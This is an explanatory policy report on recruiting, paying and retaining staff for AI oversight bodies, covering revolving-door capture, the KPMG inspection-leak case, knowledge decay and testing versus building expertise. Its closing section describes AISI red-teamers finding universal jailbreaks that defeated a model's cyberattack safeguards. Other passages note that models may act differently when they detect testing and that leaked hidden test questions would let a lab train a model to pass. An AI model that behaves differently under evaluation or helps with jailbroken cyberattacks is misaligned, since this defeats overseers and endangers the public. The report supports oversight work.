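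In a simplified example, a regulator pays 80 per cent of what a bank would offer in normal times and provides other benefits that everyone values at $50,000 a year. People whom a bank would pay less than $250,000 prefer the regulator, because the benefits are worth more to them than the lost pay. If a boom then raises bank pay by 25 per cent while public salaries stay the same, only people whose normal bank pay is below about $111,000 still prefer the regulator. It loses its ablest staff first, those who remain catch less, and misconduct rises. In a longer version of the model, young regulators learn on the job and the best of them move to banking in mid-career.

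The CV data partly support the model. Lucca and colleagues found that more regulators left for the private sector in booms, and that those with advanced degrees stayed about two years less than others. But booms did not draw away highly educated staff any faster than the rest. A degree is a crude measure of ability, so the model's prediction about who leaves could still be correct.

Retention also fell. About 88 per cent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who started two decades later.

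The timing would be particularly bad for an AI overseer because the labs hire most when AI is advancing fastest and each new model needs the most careful testing. The patent study suggests that a hiring boom would also make the remaining staff more inclined to please the labs.

### The KPMG leak

A firm can also hire officials for what they know about the regulator's plans. The audit firm KPMG did this in 2015, when it recruited Brian Sweet and Cynthia Holder from the PCAOB, the audit regulator, after several years of poor inspection results.

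According to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, Sweet later testified that KPMG's leaders questioned him about the PCAOB's plans over lunch on his first day. On his second day, a senior manager told him to remember where his paycheck came from. On his fourth day, he told his new boss, Thomas Whittle, that he knew which audits the PCAOB would inspect and had brought documents with him. Whittle came to his office that evening and asked for the list of those audits.

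Holder obtained more information from Jeffrey Wada, who still worked at the PCAOB. According to prosecutors cited by International Accounting Bulletin, Wada passed on details of the 2017 inspections after missing a promotion, and sent Holder his CV in the hope of a job at KPMG. KPMG staff used the lists to revise audits before the inspectors saw them. The scheme ended in 2017, when a KPMG partner learned from Sweet that one of her audits was on the list and reported the leak.

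Six people were convicted. Sweet, Holder, Whittle and another KPMG employee, David Britt, pleaded guilty. A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of wire fraud and conspiracy in March 2019, but acquitted both of conspiring to defraud the government, as Compliance Week reported. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison, according to Treasury & Risk's *Ex-KPMG Partner Gets a Year and a Day in Prison* (2019), and Wada received nine months, according to Law360's *USA v. Middendorf et al*.

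None of the convictions survived. Wire fraud requires the theft of property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court held in another case, *Blaszczak*, that a regulator's confidential plans are not property in this sense. Prosecutors then conceded that the PCAOB's lists were not property either, King & Spalding explains. Courts vacated the last conviction, Holder's, in March 2024, after she had served her eight-month sentence, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024).

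Other penalties remained. KPMG had paid $50 million, the SEC had barred all six from practising before it, and most had lost or given up their accounting licences, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an ethics tip line.

An AI overseer's hidden test questions are as sensitive as the PCAOB's lists, because a lab that had them could train a model to pass the tests. After *Blaszczak*, a US overseer cannot count on wire-fraud law to protect the questions, so its statute should make leaking test plans an offence in itself. The overseer could also change its tests whenever someone who knows them leaves for a lab, though writing new ones takes time.

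### How AI differs from banking and patents

An AI official who wants to work at the frontier has only a handful of possible employers, and her job is to judge all of them. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm, by contrast, can apply to many others. Rivalry between labs gives the AI official some protection, since being tough on one need not offend another. But if all the labs dislike strict officials, she has no other frontier employer to apply to.

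The kind of work an official does probably matters too. Labs employ their own safety testers, so an official who discovers how to make a model misbehave shows a skill that labs hire for. An official who delays a model's release costs the lab money and may not impress anyone there. I therefore expect the human capital account to fit testers better, and the capture account to fit officials who decide on approvals and fines.

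Officials also hold beliefs about the labs. One may think a particular lab is reckless, while another thinks it is the only responsible one. Financial disclosure forms do not reveal these beliefs, and selling shares does not remove them. A former employee may feel loyalty to her old lab or hold a grudge against it, but the evidence on such recruits is fairly reassuring. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who came from private firms and other SEC lawyers, and McCombs School of Business' *When Regulators Hire Industry Experts, Does That Sharpen Oversight — or Soften It?* reports that favouritism towards a former employer fades with time. These findings support keeping recruits away from their old lab's models at first, but not excluding them altogether, as the government did when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI.

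### Shares, recusal and waiting periods

The criminal law that keeps lent staff away from their employer's affairs also bars federal employees from matters that would directly and predictably affect their own finances, or those of a spouse or minor child. Small shareholdings are exempt only if the company is listed. An official whose shares are not exempt has to sell them, stand aside from the matters that affect them (recusal), or obtain a waiver.

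Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares in her old lab and joins an overseer that pays $276,400, the Federal Reserve Board's maximum for a specialist. If reporting a bad test result would reduce the shares' value by 5 per cent, she would lose $100,000, more than a third of her salary, so a conflict-of-interest waiver would be hard to justify.

An employee who joins the overseer from a frontier lab could keep her shares in the lab and recuse herself from work that affects it. If the overseer divides its work equally between five labs, she would miss at least a fifth of it. She might miss nearly all of it if the overseer's lawyers decided that delaying a rival's model would also affect her old lab.

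A recruit from a frontier lab could remove her financial conflict by selling her shares in it, but this could cost her a lot. If the shares had gained $1.5 million since she received them, she would owe $357,000 in federal tax at the top rate of 23.8 per cent. The government can let her postpone that tax if she obtains a certificate before selling and puts the proceeds into Treasury bonds or diversified funds. It cannot compensate her for the growth she gives up. If she holds $2 million in shares and expects them to beat such a fund by 10 percentage points a year, she would expect to lose $200,000 in the first year by selling. The pay-scale exemption adds only $79,200 to the $197,200 she could earn on the General Schedule.

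A recruit from a frontier lab may be unable to sell her shares, because employees of unlisted companies often have to wait for the company to arrange a sale. Until then, the overseer could give her work that does not affect particular labs, such as building general testing software.

Recusal from a former employer's affairs, which ordinarily lasts a year, burdens recruits less. But Public Citizen's *Conflicts of Interest and the Revolving Door* (2015) points out that recusal covers matters such as licences and investigations, not general rule-making. That is a large gap in AI, where a general rule may apply to only five companies.

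US law permanently bars former officials from representing others on specific matters they handled personally, and bars former senior officials from contacting their old agency for a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Executive Branch Post-Employment Restrictions* (2026). These rules don't restrict employment, so a CAISI tester could join a lab the day after leaving and advise it without contacting the government.

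The one-year rule applies when basic pay, excluding locality pay, reaches 86.5 per cent of level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,200 in 2026. General Schedule staff never reach that threshold because their basic pay stops at $164,301, but a specialist paid $276,400 would. A pay-scale exemption would therefore bring a waiting period unless Congress provided otherwise.

Some officials accept lower pay to avoid restrictions on the jobs they can take after leaving government. Kalmenovitz and colleagues studied the payroll records of 22 million federal employees and found that salaries at 33 agencies clustered just below the threshold that triggers these restrictions. They estimate that 49 per cent of staff at those agencies gave up pay, 7.4 per cent on average, to stay under it. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that congressional staff responded to a similar rule in the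 same way.

In their model, doubling the waiting period to two years reduces leniency by 0.5 per cent and the supply of recruits by 0.13 per cent. Both effects are small, partly because officials can avoid the rule by keeping their pay low.

Banning staff from working for the labs at all would cost far more. Some bank examiners already face a limited ban. For a year after they leave, they may not take pay from a bank they supervised. Sheila Bair, who ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation during the financial crisis, has called for a lifetime ban, PBS reported.

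The new PhD in the joining model has a $390,000 lab offer and plans to serve for two years. At the Board's pay, she joins if she values the mission at $48,700 a year or more. If a ban then kept her out of the frontier labs for a year and she took an ordinary AI job at $228,500, she would lose $161,500, or $80,750 for each year of service. Her threshold would rise to $129,450. That is higher than the $92,800 threshold on General Schedule pay with no ban, so the ban would more than cancel the benefit of the exemption.

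### Would higher public pay weaken the pull of the labs?

Raising P in the formula above reduces L − P, which reduces the reward for pleasing a future employer. Suppose leniency would raise a senior engineer's chance of getting a lab job paying $562,500 by 10 percentage points, and she would stay in it for five years.

| Public salary | Yearly gap with the lab | Expected gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|
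| $197,200 (General Schedule cap) | $365,300 | $182,650 |
| $276,400 (Federal Reserve Board) | $286,100 | $143,050 |
| $400,000 (Food and Drug Administration ceiling) | $162,500 | $81,250 |

The Board's pay removes about a fifth of the temptation, and the $400,000 ceiling removes more than half. Higher pay would also reduce the reward for showing skill by the same proportion, which would weaken a useful incentive if the human capital account is right about testers.

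A higher salary makes a lab's offer less tempting to a regulator who can stay in her job. Brezis and Weiss (1997) argue that salary cannot affect a regulator's conduct, because she receives it however she behaves. That is true if she has to leave on a fixed date, as many of the EU AI Office's contract staff do.

No study here measures how leniency changes when public pay rises, so the necessary increase has to be inferred. Patent examiners earned roughly $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while private practice offered about $100,000 to $160,000. Examiners showed favouritism even though private pay was at most about twice public pay, and often much closer. A lab would still pay a senior engineer about twice the Board's maximum. A 40 per cent increase, from the General Schedule cap to the Board's pay, therefore looks too small to remove the pull on senior staff. Matching the lab's offer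 would take a 185 per cent increase over the cap.

The form of pay also affects whether staff leave. Chen, Hajda and Kalmenovitz (2026), in *Escaping Pay-for-Performance*, found that voluntary departures rose by 43 to 57 per cent after financial regulators introduced performance pay. Staff produced more, but those who left started on salaries 53 to 69 per cent higher than those of comparable leavers from other agencies. The incentives had made them more valuable to private employers. According to a summary of the work, higher government pay reduces turnover in the paper's model, by contrast. An overseer that wants to keep its specialists should probably raise their basic salaries before it offers large bonuses.

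If the aim is only to reduce bias, closer review may be better value than higher pay. Raising the pay of 100 specialists from the General Schedule cap to $400,000 would cost about $20.3 million a year. The same money would pay for 57 more testers at the cap, including overhead, which is enough to have a second person repeat many of the most important tests.

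## How quickly does knowledge of frontier AI go out of date?

An overseer that hires an engineer from a frontier lab gets her knowledge as it stood on the day she left. Some of it may be out of date within months, though some will still be useful in ten years. Researchers have measured how job skills change and how fast AI models improve, but none of the studies discussed here gives the half-life of an overseer's knowledge, the time in which half of it goes out of date. Any view on how often an overseer should replace its staff is therefore partly a guess.

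### Four kinds of knowledge

Mathematical and statistical foundations hardly go out of date. An engineer who can work out whether a gap between two test scores is due to chance can do so for any model.

Experimental skill goes out of date slowly because most of it carries over from one model to the next. It includes designing a fair comparison, finding the fault in a failed training run, and noticing when a result is too good to be true.

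Familiarity with particular models and tools goes out of date quickly because the labs keep replacing them. It is also quick to renew, since anyone with access to a new model can start learning how it behaves.

Unpublished knowledge of how a lab trains its systems is much harder to renew, because an engineer who leaves the lab stops getting new information and usually can't look it up. This knowledge covers which methods the lab uses, what it tried and abandoned, and how its unreleased models perform. It is the core of frontier-current expertise, the working knowledge of someone who builds the newest models.

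Labs eventually publish some of what their employees know. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that labs rarely share data on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. He then publishes the record of Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. Once those figures are public, a former employee who joined the overseer no longer knows more about them than her new colleagues, but the overseer as a whole is better informed.

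### Evidence from job advertisements and pay

Deming and Noray compared about 22.7 million US job advertisements from 2007 and 2019 in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020). They counted a skill as new if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2019 and it was absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. They counted a skill as obsolete if at least 1,000 advertisements asked for it in 2007 and it was absent or at least five times rarer in 2019.

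In 2019, 47 per cent of computer and mathematical jobs required at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent of jobs in education or law. But only 16 per cent of the computer and mathematical jobs advertised in 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, so employers in this field mostly added new requirements to the old ones. About a third of the change across all jobs involved specific software, such as the rise of Python and the disappearance of Adobe Flash.

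When a tool becomes obsolete, the people who used it don't necessarily earn less. Deming and Noray cite a 2019 study by Horton and colleagues, which found that demand for Flash programming quickly died out after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Flash. The programmers' wages did not suffer because they soon learned other skills.

Senior staff have to do this relearning too. In computing, engineering and similar fields, about 41 per cent of jobs required a new skill, both at entry level and among jobs that asked for twelve years' experience. In other fields, the share fell from 29 per cent for beginners to 24 per cent for experienced staff.

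Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. In their model, a worker starts with knowledge H, learns an amount a in a year, and loses a share Δ of the total as new tasks replace old ones. She is as productive as before only if:

**(H + a)(1 − Δ) = H**

If 5 per cent of what a staff member knows goes out of date each year, she has to replace that 5 per cent to keep up. If 50 per cent goes out of date, which corresponds to a half-life of one year, she has to learn as much each year as she knows that is still current.

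Earnings are consistent with the idea of a race, but they do not measure Δ. Computer science and engineering graduates earn about 45 per cent more than other graduates early in their careers and 33 per cent more at age 50. Because this decline is net of a lot of learning on the job, their original knowledge could be going out of date much faster. The data also end in 2017, before the current generation of AI models.

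### How fast the methods change

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found algorithmic efficiency has improved roughly two- to sixfold a year. At that rate, a year after an engineer leaves a lab, her former colleagues could get the same performance with between a half and a sixth of the computing power. Most of what she knows may still be useful, because a few large changes can account for most of the gain.

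This seems to have happened in the past. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 per cent of the measured gain, on a logarithmic scale, to one change, the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If progress comes in steps, someone who leaves a lab just after a big step may stay current for years, but may be out of date almost at once if they leave just before one.

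Methods seem to matter more now than a few years ago. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, says recent improvements have come "largely without the need for larger training runs". A former insider's knowledge stays mostly intact when a lab runs her old methods on more chips, but not when the lab finds better methods.

The pace has also increased. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that Anthropic is progressing on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analyses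 the benchmarks.

Both accelerations have a less dramatic explanation, under which a former insider's knowledge would stay current for longer. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous thread on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI put two years of accumulated research into a single model in about March 2026, just as it caught up on the scale of its training runs. If so, an engineer who left OpenAI at the end of 2025 already knew much of the research behind the jump.

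*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025 came from training models to reason, which had given OpenAI a similar boost a year earlier. If so, someone who left OpenAI in 2024 knew methods that were still new at Anthropic in 2025. An overseer supervises several labs, so it can keep using knowledge that is already out of date at one of them.

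### Tests that stop working

An overseer's tests also go out of date. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied 60 benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for language models. It classed a benchmark as saturated when the scores of the five best models were too close to distinguish reliably.

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated. The share was 42.9 per cent among those released in the previous two years and 54.5 per cent among those more than five years old, but the increase with age was not statistically significant. Many benchmarks therefore saturate within two years, while others remain unsaturated after five. Benchmarks with private questions were not clearly less likely to be saturated, but the sample included only four.

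These rates may be too high. Akhtar and colleagues treated each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions, so that very large ones would not dominate the results. Suppose the best model scores 90 per cent on a benchmark of 1,000 questions and the fifth-best scores 86. Their index counts that benchmark as saturated, but by the ordinary formula the gap is about 2.8 standard errors, which chance would rarely produce.

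Even with a stricter measure, an expert who knew the most informative tests of two years ago would probably have to replace many of them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Knowing how to build a test seems to stay useful longer than knowing which test to use. Akhtar and colleagues found that larger tests and those written by experts were less often saturated.

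### When AI does more of the research

Experimental skill may now go out of date faster, because AI agents are changing how labs do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, before June 2026, agents in the company's research organisation ran for fewer total hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday.

This does not mean that AI did three-quarters of the research, because an agent's hour counts the same whether or not it produces anything useful, and people still set the priorities and judged the results. The share of tasks that agents finish without help is a better measure. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours,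 it rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

An engineer who left OpenAI in January 2026 would have missed nearly all of this, because a typical researcher there used agents only modestly then. Attendance has since fallen at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. Agents can now provide practical knowledge that was scarce a year ago. High-level planning still makes up very little of the agents' work, so judgement about which experiments are worth running has probably kept more of its value.

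### A model of turnover

If lab knowledge ages quickly, an overseer could keep its stock fresh by replacing people often. Let x be the average share of its staff's lab knowledge that is still current, q the rate at which staff leave each year, and d the yearly rate of decay. Suppose that a fully current expert replaces everyone who leaves. Replacements then raise x by q(1 − x) a year, while decay lowers it by dx. The level is steady when these are equal:

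**q(1 − x) = dx**

**x = q / (q + d)**

If everyone is equally likely to leave, the average stay is 1/q years. An illustrative half-life of one year gives d = 0.69, so x is 0.32 when the average stay is three years and 0.59 when it is one year.

Staff also learn on the job. Suppose, again as an illustration, that their work keeps half of their lab knowledge current while the other half decays. Then x rises to 0.66 for three-year stays and 0.80 for one-year stays. In this example, for an overseer with three-year stays, learning on the job raises x more than cutting the stays to one year would.

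The table also covers two drawbacks of turnover. Its fourth column gives the share of staff who have served at least two years, which is how long the SEC thought its recruits needed to become fully productive.

| Average stay | Knowledge still current | With learning on the job | Staff with at least two years' service | Recruits a year for 100 staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 59% | 80% | 14% | 100 |
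| Two years | 42% | 71% | 37% | 50 |
| Three years | 32% | 66% | 51% | 33 |
| Six years | 19% | 60% | 72% | 17 |

Moving from three-year to one-year stays nearly doubles the share of staff knowledge that is current, but it triples recruitment and leaves only one person in seven with two years' experience of the overseer's work. The others would not remember why the overseer accepted a lab's explanation last time, or what the lab promised to fix. Borrowing staff from the labs for short periods has the same drawback. Each person who leaves may also take knowledge of the overseer's tests to a lab, as happened with the PCAOB's inspection lists.

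The model also assumes that every recruit has current knowledge, but many would be new PhDs who have never worked at a lab. If only half of the replacements have current knowledge, x halves, to 0.16 for three-year stays and 0.30 for one-year stays. An overseer that needs 100 recruits a year will probably have to hire a smaller proportion of them from the labs than one that needs 33, which would cancel some of the benefit of fast turnover.

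A pay-scale exemption appears to work better for hiring junior staff than for keeping them. Weak retention matters less to an overseer that relies on turnover, but the junior recruits the exemption attracts most easily bring the least lab knowledge.

The result depends heavily on the half-life. With three-year stays and no learning on the job, x is 0.71 if the half-life is five years and 0.19 if it is six months. If knowledge aged in step with model capabilities, METR's estimate for Anthropic would imply that the half-life there is halved, but capabilities can improve without making all old methods obsolete.

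### How access slows the decay

Because x depends only on the ratio of d to q, staff could stay twice as long with no loss of current knowledge if better access to the labs halved the rate of decay. Six-year stays with a two-year half-life give the same 0.32 as three-year stays with a one-year half-life.

Access also keeps experienced staff's knowledge of the labs current, which turnover cannot do. Without it, if stays average three years and lab knowledge has a one-year half-life, only 8 per cent of the lab knowledge held by staff with at least two years' service would still be current. With a two-year half-life, the figure would be 25 per cent. An overseer needs some people who understand both the labs and its own past decisions, and fast turnover leaves it with hardly any.

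Which knowledge stays current depends on the kind of access staff have. AISI's staff test unreleased models, so they stay familiar with what the newest systems can do, but they learn much less about how the labs made them.

With computing power, staff can run their own experiments and keep their experimental skills in practice. But small experiments can be a poor guide to large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* contrasts an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over a decade with a gain of perhaps only 20-fold for small training runs. An overseer that can afford only small runs may therefore see little benefit from a method that makes a large difference at a lab.

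Internal documents and conversations with a lab's staff are the most direct way to renew unpublished knowledge. METR recently had unusually good access of this kind. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, it had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews. Anthropic also gave them data on its training methods, computing power and internal models' scores, according to a METR statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

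The visit seems to have changed the views of METR's own experts. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected AI to be accelerating research substantially but came away thinking it was. He also points out that Anthropic had published an estimate supporting this conclusion six weeks earlier, so outsiders could have learned part of this without special access. METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it judged it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

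The whole exercise took about half a year of one person's time. Six full-time specialists could repeat it twice a year at each of five labs. Paid at the GS-15 cap, they would cost about $2.1 million a year with overhead, although it might be hard to hire reviewers as good as METR's at that salary.

Knowledge gained this way is hard to pass on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help rival developers. An overseer that accepted similar terms would need secure internal records, or it would lose its understanding of the lab when the few people who had seen the evidence left.

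A lab can also refuse access altogether. When a House of Commons committee asked for the unredacted METR report, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chairman, Byrne (2026), replied the same day asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. AISI and CAISI also have to ask for such material. The EU AI Office can demand information from the labs, which could partly make up for its difficulty in recruiting lab staff.

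## Does an overseer need to know what the labs know, or only how to test them?

Most of an AI overseer's work requires the ability to test a model and check a developer's evidence, but not to build the model. Some of it, mainly inspecting how a lab trains its models and drawing out everything they can do, requires the up-to-date knowledge of a recent frontier-lab engineer. Engineers who can test a model are much less expensive to hire than those who know a frontier lab's latest methods, and there are many more of them.

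### Is checking easier than building?

Those who think an overseer only needs to know how to test models argue that checking something is usually easier than making it. A tester who gets a model to help with a cyberattack has shown that its safeguards failed, even if she knows nothing about how it was trained. An overseer's testers also see models from several labs, while a lab's staff mostly see their own. Skill in designing tests also goes out of date more slowly than knowledge of a lab's methods.

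Those who think an overseer needs up-to-date frontier expertise worry that when a test finds nothing, the model may still have the ability and the testers may not have known how to bring it out. Suppose a lab has discovered that a week of extra training on hacking exercises doubles a model's score. An overseer unaware of the method would report half the model's true ability, and nothing in its results would reveal the mistake. A recent employee of the lab would know what to try. She could also notice if the lab's evidence left out an experiment that labs normally run before a release.

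*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) takes a position in between. It accepts that companies will always do much of the most advanced testing themselves, but argues that regulators need their own testing skills to audit them.

Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different claims. Checking a model is much easier than building one when an overseer wants to show that the model is dangerous, because one successful attempt to make it do something dangerous proves it. Checking is only a little easier, and sometimes no easier, when a lab asks the overseer to agree that a model is safe, because even a hundred failed attempts don't prove that it can't be made to do something dangerous.

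### Contributing to a field and conversing with it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, which lets people do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, which lets people who cannot do the work discuss it with practitioners, follow their arguments and ask them good questions. People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with practitioners, because reading alone does not teach them which results the field trusts.

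Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but had no training in their work. He and a physicist from the field each answered seven technical questions, and nine other physicists tried to tell whose answers were whose. Seven of the nine could not decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

Frontier-current expertise is contributory expertise in building the newest models. A good tester has interactional expertise in building them and contributory expertise in testing, which is a separate field, so an overseer that hires testers is not hiring weaker lab engineers.

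Collins's experiment may not apply to AI oversight, for two reasons. He could learn from physicists because they talked to him freely, whereas a lab's staff may not discuss unpublished methods with an official. He also answered questions that other people had chosen, while an overseer has to come up with the questions, often about a method that nobody outside one company has heard of.

### German banks and their own risk models

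Bank supervisors have already tried relying on evidence produced by the firms they supervise. A bank must fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers default. Until 2007, German banks needed the same share of capital for nearly all corporate loans. New international rules called Basel II then let a bank use its own models to estimate each borrower's risk of default, and hold less capital where the estimate was low. Supervisors had to approve the models first.

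Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied 1,603 German banks, of which 45 large ones chose to use their own risk models. These banks switched over one group of loans at a time, so for several years a firm could have a loan from one bank whose risk estimate determined how much capital that bank had to hold, and a loan from another bank whose estimate did not yet affect its capital requirement. Both banks were estimating the chance that the firm would default within a year.

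Banks' estimates of the same firm's default risk in the same year were 22 to 29 per cent lower when those estimates determined how much capital the bank had to hold. If one bank put a firm's risk at 0.5 per cent, a bank whose required capital depended on its estimate would typically have put it at about 0.36 to 0.39 per cent. Across all the loans under the new system, using actual default rates instead of the banks' estimates would have raised required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76 per cent.

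The banks seem to have known that these loans were risky, because they charged interest rates at least as high as those on comparable loans under the old system. Banks understated risk most where doing so saved the most capital and when they were short of capital. But Behn and colleagues do not describe this as fraud. A bank's estimate for an existing borrower did not drop when the loan moved to the new system. The largest errors were in loans made after the reform, so it looks as if the new incentives gradually made the models less accurate at predicting risk.

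Supervisors did not catch this, although they required each model to have three years of prior use and a yearly check against results. Many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, and the supervisors lacked the staff to examine them all at once. Three economists later found the problem without having to rebuild any models, by comparing the banks' estimates with each other and with the defaults that followed. This is good evidence that knowing how to test can be enough, provided the overseer has data from every firm.

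They also had thousands of loans and several years of defaults to work with. An AI overseer cannot wait for a similar record of disasters, but it could ask labs to predict smaller things, such as how a model will score on the overseer's hidden tests or how many serious incidents users will report in the first three months. If one lab's errors always made its models look safer than they were, the overseer would have a reason to distrust its other claims.

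### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, lets manufacturers' employees approve much of the work on its behalf. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing employees in this role.

The aircraft had new software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. Boeing first designed MCAS to move part of the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees for flight at low speed. FAA test-flight staff knew about the change, but key FAA certification engineers later told the Transportation Department's inspector general that they had not known. In October 2018 and March 2019, a false reading from one sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly, and both flights crashed, killing 346 people in total.

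The FAA had a large technical staff. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) estimates from the agency's workforce plans that about 1,800 of its employees do auditing work and that about 86 per cent of those are technical specialists. Asking what would happen if the sensor failed did not require knowledge of Boeing's latest methods, but the engineers who could have asked had an outdated description of the system, and the FAA had left much of the assessment to Boeing.

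An AI overseer could make the same mistake if it tested an early version of a model and the lab kept training it before release. Hiring someone from the lab would help only if she knew about the later training. A rule that reopens the review after any significant change would work better, and an overseer can enforce it by having ordinary engineers compare the tested version with the released one.

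### Why drug reviewers need not invent drugs

Since 1962, US law has required drug companies to show through "adequate and well-controlled" studies that a drug works before they sell it. A company normally agrees with the FDA in advance on the main features of a large trial, including what the trial will measure. The company then submits data on individual patients, which FDA statisticians can use to rerun the analysis.

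A drug reviewer has to know how trials go wrong, such as when patients drop out or a company reports a different outcome from the one it planned to measure. She does not need to know how chemists found the molecule, because the trial measures its effects on patients directly. Random assignment and blinding (hiding who received the drug) also make it hard for a company to bias the result.

The German banks also had to prove their case, and their supervisors still missed the problem. But the banks produced the estimates themselves and could influence them in many small ways. Requiring evidence in a fixed form therefore lets a regulator manage with less expertise only if the form limits how much the firm can influence the result.

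AI has no equivalent of the controlled trial yet. Labs choose many of their own tests and report the results in different ways. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. An overseer could still copy parts of the drug system, such as agreeing on tests before a lab sees the results and requiring the raw records. Each would shift work from the overseer's scarce specialists to the lab's.

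### How complexity helps the firm

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, models a regulator whose only source of expertise is the industry it regulates. In the model, a legislature decides whether to give an agency power over a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, and the agency can learn this only by watching how the firm regulates itself. The more complex the policy area, the closer the outcome comes to what the firm wants.

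As a simplified example, suppose a lab proposes a safeguard that is weaker than the overseer would like and would allow $3 billion of harm. The overseer could write its own rule, but it understands so little that its mistakes would probably cost $5 billion, so it accepts the lab's proposal. If the technology becomes more complex and the expected cost of the overseer's mistakes rises to $8 billion, the lab can propose a safeguard that allows $7 billion of harm and the overseer will still accept it.

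McCarty also found that a firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears the agency will use the resulting information against it. If a strict AI overseer relied on the labs' safety research, the labs might therefore do less of it.

The model assumes that the regulator has no other way to learn. That assumption only partly holds for AISI, which tests AI models itself. A Tobin Project volume on regulatory capture lists "cultivation of diverse and independent experts" among its remedies, citing McCarty's chapter and two others. The law can also change who loses when the regulator is ignorant. In the example, the overseer has to adopt one rule or the other, so its ignorance helps the lab. But an FDA reviewer who does not understand an application can refuse to approve it, which gives the company a strong reason to explain.

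### What AISI's tests have found

AISI's best-documented successes are jailbreaks, prompts or techniques that get a model past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many forbidden requests without changes. OpenAI's 2026 system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing. AISI often developed them within hours, and the jailbroken model appeared to be as good at hacking as before. OpenAI worked to block each one, but AISI expected further testing to find more.

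OpenAI had also searched for jailbreaks itself, using more than 700,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, and had hired four private testing organisations. So testers who had no part in building the model could repeatedly defeat safeguards that its builders had put great effort into. Unlike real attackers, however, AISI could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and the reasoning of the system that blocks harmful answers, and could see at once whether an attempt had triggered a block.

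Transformer found that the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses discovered by AISI and none by CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the labs did not publish. But although its specialists are very able, it has less than a third of AISI's staff, so the difference suggests that a few excellent people cannot replace a large team of testers.

AISI also sometimes lacked time or access to a model, which had little to do with what its staff knew. It had little time to study whether people could monitor GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, and did not finish testing the model as an agent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Anthropic did not give AISI access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September 2026, so even a former Anthropic engineer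 on AISI's staff could not have tested it then.

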